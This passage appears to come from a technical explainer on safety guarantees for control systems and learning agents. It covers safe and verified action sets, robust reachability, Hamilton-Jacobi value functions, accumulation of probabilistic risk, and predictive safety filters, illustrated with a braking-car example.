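The objection holds where a designer accepts some probability of failure. Each risky action then uses up part of the accepted probability, so whether the agent may take it depends on what else the agent will do. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives a case with two states in which a designer can permit a risky action in either state but not both, so no single list of permitted actions for each state is the most permissive. A worst-case definition avoids this problem because it excludes any action that might lead to the inescapable state, regardless of how often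 the agent would take it.

### Actions that a checker can verify

A program that decides which actions to let through rarely knows A*(x) exactly. Krasowski and colleagues therefore distinguish the safe actions from those that a given checking method can prove safe, which form the *verified action set*. The sets are nested:

verified actions ⊆ safe actions ⊆ all actions.

At distance 6 and speed 3, the driver has three actions. Two are in the safe action set, but an engineer who uses the squared-speed rule verifies only one. A sound checker may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. Typically, it computes a region guaranteed to contain every possible next state and accepts the action if the whole region lies inside a known safe set. The checker rejects more safe actions when this region is looser.

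The quality of the backup policy also affects how much a method can verify. Hans and colleagues judged actions in the gas turbine by what would happen if a backup policy took over afterwards. One experiment used an existing controller as the backup, and another used a policy learned from a demonstration of just 324 steps. Both experiments avoided damage, but the learned backup was worse at keeping the humming down, so the program classified actions as unsafe earlier than necessary and explored less of the turbine's range.

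*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) describes a filter that permits all of an agent's safe actions and no others as minimally interfering. Blocking a safe action would restrict the agent unnecessarily, and permitting an unsafe one would break the safety guarantee.

Shrinking the safe action set to a subset is risky because the subset may be empty even where safe actions exist, and the induction argument needs a permitted action at every step. For example, a checker might approve holding speed at distance 6 and then fail to prove, at distance 3, that braking is safe. Krasowski and colleagues rule this out by accepting an action only if at least one verified action exists in the next state. A checker based on a control invariant set meets this condition automatically, though Walter and colleagues warn that the condition can fail if the checker predicts the next state too loosely.

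In continuous time, *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes the safe action set with a function V(x), which measures how far the agent can guarantee to stay from the unsafe set over the whole future. Where V is positive, every action is safe, because no action can use up the remaining margin instantly. Where V is zero, the safe actions are those that keep it at zero. Where V is negative, no action is safe.

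A computer, however, acts at intervals. The braking car at distance 6 and speed 3 has 3 units to spare, but one step of acceleration is still too much. Borquez and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in a simulated blimp flying among spherical obstacles. Filters that intervened only at the boundary let the blimp slightly enter the obstacles, partly because the program acted in discrete steps and partly because it had computed V on a grid. A filter that limited how fast V could fall kept the blimp clear of the obstacles.

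### When no action is safe

In a doomed state the safe action set is empty, so the definition doesn't distinguish between actions, even if their consequences differ greatly. At distance 2 and speed 4, the car hits the wall whatever the driver does, but braking reduces the impact speed from 4 to 3. A critic could fairly complain that the definition gives no guidance when a driver most needs it.

By the induction argument, an agent that starts in a safe state and takes only safe actions never reaches a state with no safe actions. If it does reach one, then the starting state was already unsafe, someone skipped a check, or the world behaved in a way that the model excluded. This guarantee is a good reason to keep the definition, but such failures do happen, so a designer needs a second rule for choosing among actions when none are safe.

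Some theoretical work does not specify what an agent does when its set of safe actions is empty. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), for example, makes no assumption about this case and separately assumes that the agent never gets stuck. Practical systems need a way to choose an action in this case. The function V of Borquez and colleagues can still rank actions when it is negative, because it measures how far into the unsafe set the agent will go. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives autonomous ships an emergency controller for encounters in which the other vessel ignores the collision rules. The controller is designed to minimise the risk of collision, but it no longer guarantees that the ship will avoid one.

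Another response is to change what counts as a failure. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which a collision that another party makes inevitable is not the agent's fault and does not count as unsafe. Under this definition, an agent may again have safe actions in heavy traffic, where a reckless enough driver can hit almost anyone. The definition is defensible as a rule about blame, but it does not protect passengers, who may want the car to swerve even when the other driver is at fault.

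An empty *verified* action set is much less serious than an empty safe action set, because safe actions may still exist that the checker could not verify. When the verified set is empty, the self-driving cars in Krasowski's work switch to a fail-safe planner, which either follows the car in front at a provably safe distance or brakes.

### Safety without progress

Krasowski and colleagues point out that doing nothing is normally an available action. If a parked car is safe, staying parked forever counts as a safe continuation, so the car satisfies the definition even though it never goes anywhere.

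However, the definition only excludes actions and does not choose among the rest. Holding speed is safe for the driver at distance 6 because the car could still stop at the wall and stay there, but the driver does not have to stop.

The objection is stronger against a checker that can verify little besides stopping. Krasowski notes that if the safety specification for an urban intersection is too loose, standing still may be the only action a program can verify. Her own cars had a similar problem after she added a check for intersections. They caused no collisions there, but they reached their destinations significantly less often, mainly because they waited until the intersection was certain to be free. The check ignored right of way, so a car could not rely on others to yield.

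Engineers treat progress as a separate requirement, called *liveness*. Borquez and colleagues define the set of live controls in the same way as the set of safe ones, as the controls after which the system can still reach a target by a deadline, whatever the disturbances do. Picking an action that belongs to both sets does not guarantee both properties. Suppose a lorry's only route to its destination crosses a bridge that will collapse just after the lorry reaches the far side, taking the road there and the lorry with it. Driving towards the bridge is safe, because the lorry can stop before it, and live, because the lorry can reach the other side. But no single continuation keeps the lorry safe and gets it to its destination, so the designer has to look for continuations that meet both requirements together.

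### Harms missing from the unsafe set

The induction argument proves that the agent never enters the states that the designer declared unsafe. If the designer forgot a harm, an agent restricted to safe actions may still cause it. In her experiments, Krasowski first verified that her cars changed lanes and followed lanes safely. The verification worked as intended, but the cars still caused collisions at intersections, which that specification did not cover.

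Leaving states out of the unsafe set can also make the test wrong about actions that don't lead directly to those states. Suppose people sometimes stand within 2 units of the braking car's wall, so distances 0 and 1 should have been in the unsafe set. The car then needs 2 more units at every speed. At distance 6 and speed 3, braking is still safe because it leads to distance 4 at speed 2, where the car needs 3 units. Holding speed, which the original test counted as safe, leads to distance 3. That distance is outside the corrected unsafe set, but at speed 3 the car now needs 5 units and can't stop in time.

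Adding states to the unsafe set can only shrink the maximal safe set, and with it the safe action set in every state. So if the declared unsafe set is incomplete but otherwise correct, every action that an exact test rejects is unsafe, but some of the actions it approves may be unsafe too.

Designers can often handle harms that seem hard to express as states, such as exceeding a yearly limit on emissions or failing to carry out a required manoeuvre, by adding the missing information to the state. For example, they can add a running total of emissions. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often do this for safety-relevant quantities. For traffic rules, Krasowski uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. She still has to translate the rules from ordinary language, and because they are often ambiguous, the translation may contain errors that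 carry over into the guarantee.

Turchetta and colleagues let the agent find the dangerous states itself. Their rover measures a safety quantity as it moves and infers nearby values by assuming that similar places are similarly safe. They concede that avoiding every unsafe state is impossible without any such prior knowledge. Their method can locate an unmapped cliff, but only because the designer already knew that steepness was dangerous and programmed the rover to measure it.

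## Worst-case uncertainty and the order of choices

In the braking example, the car always ends up exactly where its driver expects, but a real car on a wet road may slide further. With disturbances, the next state is f(x, a, w), where the disturbance w can be anything in a set W that the engineer specifies, such as all winds up to a certain strength.

A set C of allowed states is *robust control invariant* if every state x in C has an available action a for which f(x, a, w) lies in C for every disturbance w in W. The agent needs a single action that works for all disturbances because it acts before it knows which will occur. As in the case without disturbances, a largest such set exists, though it may be empty.

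An action is *robustly safe* if every next state it could produce is in a robust control invariant set. The induction argument for repeated checks still works, as long as every disturbance lies in W.

W may vary with the state and the action, since a fast car can slide further than a slow one. Bertsekas's *Infinite Time Reachability* allows this but does not let W depend on earlier disturbances. An engineer who knows that two strong gusts never come in a row can still use this by including the last gust in the state.

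### A game against Nature

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, showed how to calculate the states from which a controller can keep a system within a region for a given number of steps, whatever the disturbances. Others had treated parts of the problem before. Bertsekas and Rhodes assumed only that each disturbance lies in a known bounded set, and they planned for the worst combination. The most common approach at the time modeled disturbances as random and aimed for good average performance. They suggested chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry as applications, since both may have limits that the system must never exceed.

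The problem can be treated as a game in which the controller and "Nature" take turns. Nature picks the starting state, the controller picks an action, Nature picks a disturbance, and so on, with each player knowing all the earlier moves. Real disturbances such as weather are not deliberate, but treating them as an opponent's moves ensures that the calculation covers every possible sequence of disturbances.

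The calculation works backwards from the last step. Suppose the system must be in a set T at the next step.

1. Shrink T to the set E of points from which no disturbance can push the system out of T.
2. Find the states from which some action would bring the system into E if no disturbance acted.
3. Keep those that also lie in the permitted region, and use them as T for the step before.

Without disturbances, E is the same as T, and the calculation becomes the deletion procedure. From any state that the calculation removes, Nature can eventually force the system out of the region, whatever the controller does.

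If T is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, only the extreme disturbances need to be checked for the first step. For example, if the strongest gust from the left and the strongest from the right both leave an aircraft inside a straight corridor, so does every gust in between.

Mitchell later complained that authors use the same terms for reachability problems that treat inputs differently. *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) proposes the label "robust controlled" for problems where the agent and the disturbance work against each other.

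### The slipping car

Suppose the braking car may slip one extra unit in any step that ends with it moving. Its new distance is then d' = d − v' − w, where w is 0 or 1 if v' > 0, and 0 if the car has stopped.

The worst disturbance is always a slip, and the best response is always to brake. A car that brakes from speed v makes v − 1 steps that end with it still moving, so it may slip v − 1 times before it stops. It therefore needs v − 1 units more than before, and for speeds of 1 and above the shortest safe distance is

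v(v − 1)/2 + (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v + 2)/2.

This gives 0 at speed 1, 2 at speed 2, 5 at speed 3 and 9 at speed 4. The method of Bertsekas and Rhodes gives the same numbers. At speed 2 the car needs a distance of 2, so it must be at least 3 away before the slip. A car that brakes from speed 3 covers 2 units, so it must start at least 5 away.

At distance 6 and speed 3, the driver now has only one safe action:

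| Action | Next distance | Next speed | Distance needed at that speed | Robustly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4, or 3 with a slip | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Hold speed | 3, or 2 with a slip | 3 | 5 | No |
| Accelerate | 2, or 1 with a slip | 4 | 9 | No |

On the dry road, holding speed leaves the car with exactly the 3 units it needs. On the slippery road, it needs 5 units and may have only 2. The number of states that are allowed but not safe rises from ten to sixteen.

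A small change to W can remove every safe state. If the car could also slip while standing still, as on an icy slope, then in the worst case it would slide one unit closer to the wall at every step. It would eventually hit the wall from any starting distance, so no state would be robustly safe.

### Fixed plans, reactions and foresight

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the middle of a narrow street, and an approaching car is too close to stop. She is about to step left or right, and whichever she chooses, the other side will be clear.

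If the driver has to fix a plan now, no plan is safe, because the pedestrian may step to the side he has chosen. If he can first see which way she steps and then steer the other way, he can avoid her, provided she moves early enough. If he needs one second to change course, he can react in time when she steps two seconds before the car arrives, but when she steps half a second before, only a driver who foresaw her step could avoid her.

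These three drivers correspond to different orders of choice:

- **Fixed plan:** some sequence of actions works against every sequence of disturbances.
- **Reaction:** some first action exists such that, for every first disturbance, some second action exists, and so on.
- **Foresight:** for every sequence of disturbances, some sequence of actions works.

A state that is safe with a fixed (*open-loop*) plan is also safe for an agent that can react to the current state (*feedback*), since the agent can ignore what it sees and follow the plan. A state that is safe for a reacting agent is also safe for one that knows all the disturbances in advance. Robust control invariance assumes feedback. An engineer may therefore reject safe states by requiring a fixed plan, or accept unsafe ones by choosing the best actions separately for each disturbance sequence.

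The order of choices makes no difference in the slipping car example. Braking at every step is a fixed plan that works against any pattern of slips, and a driver who knew the car would slip every time would still need the same distance. The order matters when the best action depends on which disturbance occurs, as in the pedestrian example.

The same issue arises within a single step. A goalkeeper may have to dive for a penalty before he can tell where the ball is going. Every shot could be saved by some dive, but no single dive saves every shot. An engineer who calls an action set safe because it contains a good action for each disturbance makes the mistake of assuming that the controller can see the disturbance before it acts.

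### Planning to react in traffic

Planning software for self-driving cars often looks for a fixed plan, a single trajectory that avoids everywhere other vehicles could be at each future moment. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) shows how restrictive this can be, using the example of a fast car trying to overtake a slow one in the next lane. The slow car might change lanes, so within a few seconds the places it could be cover the whole road. A fixed plan therefore keeps the fast car behind, even though the slow car cannot fully block both lanes at once.

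Da points out that such software typically makes a new plan about ten times a second. The car therefore drives only the first tenth of a second of a plan that may cover ten seconds or more, and it will have more information about the other vehicles before it gets to the rest.

He therefore has the planner produce a *strategy*, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future of the other road users. First, each trajectory must avoid a collision in its own future. Second, if two futures look the same up to a certain moment, their trajectories must be the same up to that moment plus the sensing delay. The second requirement prevents the strategy from relying on foresight, so the car may swerve when the slow car starts to change lanes, but not earlier.

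Da proves that a car following such a strategy will not collide during the planning period if the real future is one of those considered. The car does not know which future is real, but the strategy prescribes the same movement now for every future that still fits what the car has observed, so it can follow the plan for any of them.

The guarantee ends with the planning period, because neither requirement includes finishing in a safe state. A strategy could meet both and still leave the car too close to a wall to stop. To guarantee safety indefinitely, an engineer must also require every trajectory to end in a robust control invariant set.

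Da compared a reactive planner of this kind with one that looks for a single trajectory, using 100 variations of each traffic situation in a simulator. When overtaking, the reactive planner always got past the slow car without a collision, while the single-trajectory planner never got past. At a crossing, neither planner had a collision, and the reactive one went first in about 36% of runs, compared with 12% for the other. When merging into dense traffic, the reactive planner collided in 5% of runs and the other in 16%. Da explains that the scripted cars sometimes behaved unrealistically or maliciously, for example when one braked ahead and the one right behind it did not. Tests with scripted cars show how much progress a car can gain by planning to react, but not how often real drivers stay within the predicted futures.

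Da presents this as the first framework for self-driving cars that accounts for how the car will react. The idea is much older in control theory, since the controller in Bertsekas and Rhodes's game already observes each disturbance before its next move. Reacting requires working sensors. If they fail just after the car has made a plan, only a fixed plan can keep it safe, and Da acknowledges that none may exist. He recommends a separate fallback for that case.

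### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

The game so far has only two results, safe or unsafe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also measures how safe a state is, with the function V that Borquez and colleagues use to describe safe actions. Let g(x) be the distance from x to the edge of the unsafe set, counted as positive outside the set and negative inside. The *value* of the game is

V(x, T) = min over γ, max over a, min over s of g(ξ(s)).

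The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the starting state, and T is the length of time under consideration.
- a is the agent's schedule of actions over that time.
- γ is a rule that picks the disturbance at each moment, based on the agent's actions up to and including that moment.
- s is any time from 0 to T, and ξ(s) is the state at time s when the system starts at x and follows a and γ.

The innermost minimum is the distance to the unsafe set at the closest approach. The agent tries to maximize this distance, and the disturbance tries to minimize it. Mathematicians write "inf" and "sup" instead of the outer minimum and maximum because the players may be able to approach the best result without reaching it. The disturbance can respond to everything the agent does, because γ is a rule for responding to the agent rather than a fixed schedule. The disturbance is therefore not at a disadvantage,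 even though it appears to choose first.

If touching the unsafe set counts as failure, the states safe for time T are those where V(x, T) > 0. From these states the agent can always keep some distance from the unsafe set. Where V(x, T) ≤ 0, some rule γ brings the system into the unsafe set whatever the agent does.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, a recursive equation gives the value for unlimited time. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, write it for a racing car without disturbances. Adding the worst disturbance gives

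V(x) = min{ g(x), max over a of min over w of V(f(x, a, w)) }.

For the slipping car, g is the distance d to the wall, and V is d minus the distance needed to stop. At distance 6 and speed 3, V is 6 − 5 = 1, so the driver can guarantee stopping with one unit to spare. Braking keeps V at 1 or higher. Holding speed may reduce V to −3, and accelerating may reduce it to −8, meaning the car would overshoot the wall's face by 3 or 8 units. This car can touch the wall without harm, so states where V is exactly 0 are also safe.

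In continuous time, V satisfies a differential equation:

∂V/∂T = min{ 0, H(x, ∇V) }, with V(x, 0) = g(x).

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, the direction and rate of its steepest increase. H(x, ∇V) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, under the best action and the worst disturbance:

H(x, p) = max over a of min over w of p · f(x, a, w),

where f now gives the system's velocity. If the agent can stop V from falling, then H is at least 0 and a longer period does not reduce the value. Otherwise V falls at the rate H.

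Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, explain that without the 0, the equation would describe the reachable set at the end of the period rather than the reachable tube. In their proof, they let the disturbance freeze the system once it is inside the unsafe set.

Because of the 0, V also never rises as T increases. A positive value for a ten-second horizon therefore doesn't guarantee safety in the eleventh second, just as stopping the deletion procedure early can leave unsafe states behind. An engineer who wants permanent safety must keep extending T until V stops changing. *What is Safety Analysis for Autonomous Systems?* points out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

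Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance respond instantly to the agent's current action, which gives it a slight advantage over a real gust of wind. They accept this because it can make the calculated unsafe region too large but never too small. They warn that the method may be too pessimistic about unknown constants, such as a vehicle's weight. If w includes the weight, the calculation allows for the weight changing from moment to moment.

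*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual theorem for reading the safe set off V lacks a condition. Its counterexample is like a boat drifting towards an infinitely thin post. The helmsman can push the boat sideways at any speed up to 1, while the wind always pushes it at exactly 1, either left or right. By switching direction rapidly, the wind can bring the boat arbitrarily close to the post, so V is 0 and the theorem classes the starting state as unsafe. But once the boat is slightly off its collision course, the helmsman can steer further away at full speed. The wind can then at most keep the gap from growing, so the boat always misses.

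The missing condition is that the velocities the disturbances can produce form a convex set for each state and action. This holds if the wind can also blow at every speed between its two extremes. In the boat example, the mistake makes a safe state look unsafe. Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners don't need to be immediately concerned about such errors.

### When the world exceeds the bounds

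All of these guarantees assume that f is right and that every disturbance stays within W, but real disturbances may fall outside W. Suppose the slipping car is at distance 5 and speed 3, where it is just safe. If it brakes but slips by two units instead of one, it is at distance 1 and speed 2. It then hits the wall after one more ordinary slip, even though the driver followed the rules throughout.

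Making W larger reduces the danger but leaves fewer safe actions. This tradeoff is particularly awkward when W must cover human decisions. Oh and colleagues note that robots designed to withstand the worst of these may behave far too cautiously. Assuming other drivers obey traffic rules keeps W smaller but gives only "legal" safety.

One reply to the objection is *conformance testing*. Engineers record how the real system behaves and check whether the model could have produced each recording with disturbances from W. If so, the model is *conformant* with the recordings. For the slipping car, they would subtract the new speed and new distance from the old distance at each step. If the result is always 0 or 1 when the car is moving, the recordings fit the bound. If they find a 2, they have to enlarge W and recalculate the safe set.

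Passing the test does not prove that the bound always holds. Suppose engineers record 1,000 independent steps and find no slip above 1. At the usual 95% confidence level, they still cannot rule out a 0.3% chance of a larger slip at each step. If that were the true chance, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one larger slip in the next 1,000 steps. Recordings from summer are also little guide to driving on ice.

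A cautious safe set can protect against errors in W. The rule that the distance must be at least the square of the speed was designed for a car that never slips. But it also works for slips of up to two units, because a car that satisfies the rule still satisfies it after braking. Engineers can therefore give up some safe actions to protect against slips they failed to predict.

Another option is to learn the bounds from data. In the methods that Schoellig and colleagues review, a program fits a model of the dynamics and also estimates how wrong the model may be. Linear regression, for example, can give a region of plausible coefficients. Gaussian processes, which estimate an unknown function and the uncertainty in that estimate, give a range of plausible dynamics. A controller can then treat anything in that region or range as a possible disturbance.

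Learning the bounds replaces a guess about the size of disturbances with assumptions about the model and the data. A Gaussian process, for example, needs a prior description of the possible dynamics and the measurement noise. Schoellig and colleagues warn that a related method, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident if the engineer assumes the wrong form for the dynamics. Learned bounds also usually hold only with a chosen probability.

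### Why probability limits do not add up

An engineer who can't find a reliable worst-case bound may decide to accept a small chance of failure. The test could then permit an action if some continuation keeps the combined risk of the action and everything after it below 5%. Repeating this check at every step does not keep the risk over the whole sequence below 5%.

Suppose a machine can stop safely at any time, and each further step of work has a 4% chance of causing an accident. Before each step, a checker approves the step if it can be followed by a continuation that keeps the risk from that point below 5%. Taking the step and then stopping has a risk of 4%, so the checker approves every step the machine reaches without an accident. If the machine keeps working for 20 steps, its chance of avoiding an accident is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%, so the total risk is about 56%.

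Each check was correct by itself, but it assessed a continuation that the machine did not follow and did not count the risk that the machine had already taken. The worst-case test has the same structure, but it permits no risk at any step, so no risk can build up.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) states the general result for AI agents on long tasks. If the chance of a violation, given that none has happened yet, stays above some fixed positive number at every safety-critical opportunity, the chance of at least one violation approaches 100% as opportunities continue. This need not happen if the chances at each opportunity shrink quickly enough. For example, if they start at 4% and halve each time, the chance of at least one violation never exceeds 8%.

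Risk may also stop building up when it all comes from one unknown fact. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) considers a robot that is unsure where obstacles are. Each estimated obstacle is surrounded by a "shadow", a region that contains the real obstacle with at least a chosen probability. If the robot stays out of every shadow, its total risk of collision is at most the sum of the chances that an obstacle extends beyond its shadow. This limit stays the same however far the robot drives and however often it passes the same obstacle.

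The problem can return if the robot changes its plans as it observes more. Axelrod and colleagues therefore call a policy safe only if its risk over the robot's whole lifetime stays below the limit, whatever the robot observes. This definition would rule out the machine's policy of always taking one more step.

Some controllers limit only the chance of failure in the next instant, because this is quick to calculate. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) warns that small chances of failure can accumulate into unsafe behaviour. An engineer can compensate by setting a stricter limit for each step. To keep the total risk to at most 5% over 20 steps, a limit of 0.25% per step is enough, since 20 × 0.25% = 5%. Over 1,000 steps, the limit would be 0.005% per step.

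*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) objects that this forbids almost all risk on long missions. It is also unnecessarily strict when failures tend to occur together. If each of 20 steps has a 4% chance of failure, but all the failures would happen on the same icy days, the total risk is only 4%. The paper therefore limits the risk over the whole mission.

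Another approach divides a long run into blocks and adds up their risk limits. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that the total chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to time. The bound is useful for short runs, but with a limit of 5% per block, it reaches 100% after 20 blocks and no longer guarantees anything.

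A checker can also look further ahead. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) requires the probability of staying safe over a long period to exceed a threshold at every step. If the period has a fixed end time, the first check covers the whole run. If the period moves forward with time, risk can still build up from one period to the next. In either case, the checker must calculate the probability for what the machine will do, not for a stop it may never make.

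A checker can instead track the risk taken so far. *Vulcan* (2018), a planning algorithm for problems with limits on total risk, tracks the combined chance of failure along each sequence of states and actions to keep the whole plan within its limit. With a total limit of 5%, the machine could take a first step with a 4% risk. A second step with the same risk would bring the total to 7.84%, so the checker would reject it, even though the physical situation is the same before both steps. The machine's safe actions therefore depend on its history, unless the engineer makes the risk already taken part of the state.

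## Certifying an action without computing the whole safe set

For the braking car, one number per speed describes the whole maximal safe set. Few systems allow such a shortcut, so a program usually has to store a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 points along each dimension, three state variables need a million points and six need 10¹², which is eight terabytes at eight bytes per point. Borquez and colleagues used about 5.6 million points for their blimp, which has four state variables. For a rocket with six, they trained a neural network instead of using a grid.

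An agent only has to judge the action it is about to take, so it can often prove that action safe without knowing the maximal safe set. The methods for doing this all rely on approximations, which can be harmless or dangerous depending on the direction of their error.

### Which errors are tolerable

As before, a checker accepts an action if all the next states it predicts lie in a known safe set. The predicted states must form an *outer approximation*, which contains every state that could really follow. The known safe states must form an *inner approximation*, which contains no state outside the maximal safe set. If the prediction fits inside the known safe states, then

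real next states ⊆ predicted states ⊆ known safe states ⊆ maximal safe set,

and the action is safe.

This chain breaks if the checker leaves out even one possible next state. Suppose the slipping car is at distance 4 and speed 2. Holding that speed takes it to distance 2, or to distance 1 if it slips, and at speed 2 it needs a distance of at least 2 to be sure of stopping in time. A checker that ignores slips predicts distance 2 and accepts the action, but after a slip the car may be unable to stop in time.

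The tolerable error is to reject a safe action, which leaves the agent with fewer choices. At distance 6 and speed 3, the slipping car's only safe action is to brake, which leads to distance 3 or 4 at speed 2. A checker that uses the squared-speed rule requires a distance of 4 at speed 2, so it rejects braking too, because the distance could be 3. The checker has not approved anything dangerous, but the car now needs another source of safe actions.

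### A finite plan that gives permanent protection

A driver can tell that she is able to stop before a wall without mapping every safe state. An engineer can apply the same idea to other systems by choosing a *terminal set*, a control invariant set that is easy to find in advance. For a car, it may contain the stationary states. A proposed action is safe if a finite plan leads from the next state to the terminal set through allowed states only, because the agent can then stay in that set.

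A *safety filter* is a component that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if it cannot verify it. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, credit Wabersich and Zeilinger with the first *predictive safety filter*, which searches for a finite plan of this kind at every step. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, use a version that works as follows:

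1. Predict the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. Search for a plan of N actions from that state that passes only through allowed states and ends in the terminal set.
3. If the search finds one, execute the proposed action and store the plan.
4. If it does not, execute the first action of the plan already in storage and keep the rest.

Suppose the braking car on the dry road is at distance 6 and speed 3, N is 4, and the agent proposes to hold speed. The car would then be at distance 3 and speed 3. From there it can brake three times, which takes it to distances 1, 0 and 0, and then stay where it is. The filter stores this plan and lets the car hold speed. At the next step the agent proposes to hold speed again. Doing so would leave no plan that avoids the wall, so the filter instead executes the first stored action, which is to brake.

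Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter combines the check and the replacement in one optimisation problem. It chooses a plan a₀, a₁, ..., a_N₋₁ from the present state that

minimises |a₀ − proposed action|²,

subject to the same requirements on the states along the way and at the end. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter executes the closest action that can begin one. This often changes the agent's behaviour less than a switch to the stored plan would.

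Each plan covers only N steps, but the protection lasts indefinitely. The proof is by induction and assumes for now that there are no disturbances. Suppose that at some step the agent has a stored plan of N actions that leads from its present state through allowed states to the terminal set. If the next check succeeds, the agent gets a new plan of the same kind. If the check fails, the agent executes the first stored action, and the remaining N − 1 actions still lead to the terminal set. Some further action keeps the system in that set, so adding it to the end gives a plan of N actions again. Either way, the agent has a suitable plan at the next step. Every state it visits lies on one of these plans and is therefore allowed.

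The induction needs a first plan. Park and colleagues assume that the filter accepts the agent's first action. An engineer can instead switch the system on inside the terminal set, for example with the car parked, so that staying put serves as the first plan.

A short plan makes the filter more cautious. With N = 2, the filter would not let the braking car hold speed 3 even 1,000 units from the wall, because the car cannot stop from that speed in two steps. With N = 4, the filter accepts every safe action, since the car can stop from its top speed in four steps. Stopping the deletion procedure early can instead allow unsafe actions, because it does not require the car to end up in a place where it can stay.

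The terminal set can be much smaller than the set of states from which the filter can verify an action. Schoellig and colleagues explain that planning enlarges the verified region but requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. For linear dynamics and flat-sided constraint sets, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle well. For nonlinear dynamics, a solver may fail to find a plan that exists. The filter then rejects a safe action, but the stored plan still keeps the agent safe.

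*Model predictive shielding*, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching. It accepts the proposed action if that policy would keep the system safe afterwards. If the backup policy is full braking, for example, the method would reject an action after which a car could avoid an obstacle only by swerving.

### Enclosing all the states that disturbances could cause

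With disturbances such as gusts or slips, a plan can lead to many different states, and the filter must show that all of them are acceptable. It can do this by enclosing them in a simple shape and checking that every state in the shape is acceptable, since it cannot simulate every possible pattern of disturbances.

One common choice is a *zonotope*, which consists of all the points

c + s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + ... + sₚgₚ, with each s between −1 and 1.

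Here c is the centre, and the vectors g₁ to gₚ, called *generators*, are directions in which the state may vary. A two-dimensional zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. A ten-dimensional zonotope with 30 generators takes 310 numbers to store, whereas a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁰.

Linear dynamics turn one zonotope into another exactly, so a program only has to transform the centre and each generator. A disturbance adds new generators. Suppose the slipping car's distance and speed no longer have to be whole numbers, and its sensors measure a distance of 6 ± 0.5 and a speed of 3 ± 0.2. The zonotope of possible states has centre (6, 3) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2). A slip of between 0 and 1 moves the centre 0.5 closer to the wall and adds a generator of (0.5, 0).

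After the car brakes once, the centre is (3.5, 2). The speed generator has become (−0.2, 0.2), because a faster car will also be nearer the wall. The largest possible error in the distance is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' distance entries, which has risen from 0.5 to 1.2. After a second braking step it is 1.9. The car is then between 0.1 and 3.9 from the wall, so the filter can only just confirm that it hasn't crashed yet.

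The enclosure can also grow for reasons unrelated to the real system. A program may merge generators to keep their number manageable, which makes the shape slightly larger. The choice of shape can also cause growth. Suppose a square of possible states turns by 45 degrees at each step without growing, and a program encloses the result in an upright box each time, then uses that box for the next step. Each box is √2 times as wide as the one before, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the square. A zonotope can turn with the square and stay the same size.

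Nonlinear dynamics add an approximation error. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) replaces the dynamics with a polynomial and adds a set that covers this error. It uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which also allow products of the factors s, so they can curve around an obstacle.

Kochdumper and colleagues enclose the results of all available actions in a single calculation. Some factors in the calculation represent the choice of action, and others represent noise and approximation error. The agent controls only the action factors, so the program enlarges each obstacle by the most the other factors could contribute. In their example, the system is clear of the obstacle if x₁ + 4x₂ is below 8, and the uncertainty can change x₁ by up to 0.1, so the part that depends on the action must stay below 7.9.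 This gives an inequality in the action, and an optimiser finds the action closest to the agent's proposal among those that satisfy it.

They applied the method to a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, looking three seconds ahead. To run faster, their program can replace the polynomial zonotopes with ordinary ones, which simplifies the optimisation. The simpler test accepts only actions that the original would accept, but not all of them. Satisfying their inequalities keeps the system clear of obstacles only up to the planning horizon, so for permanent safety the plan must also end in an invariant set.

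Enclosures grow fastest when the dynamics are unstable. Suppose the ball on the hill doubles its distance from the top each second, and wind also shifts it by up to 0.1 metres per second either way. If the agent follows a fixed sequence of pushes, the maximum error grows from 0.1 to 0.3, then 0.7, then 1.5 metres. The largest robust control invariant set extends only 0.9 metres from the top, so no fixed four-step plan can guarantee that the ball ends inside it.

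The plan can instead include a rule for correcting deviations. If the agent adds a push of minus twice the ball's deviation from its planned position, the next deviation is only what the latest gust adds, which never exceeds 0.1 metres. These corrections need up to 0.2 metres of the agent's one-metre push, which leaves 0.8 metres for the planned pushes.

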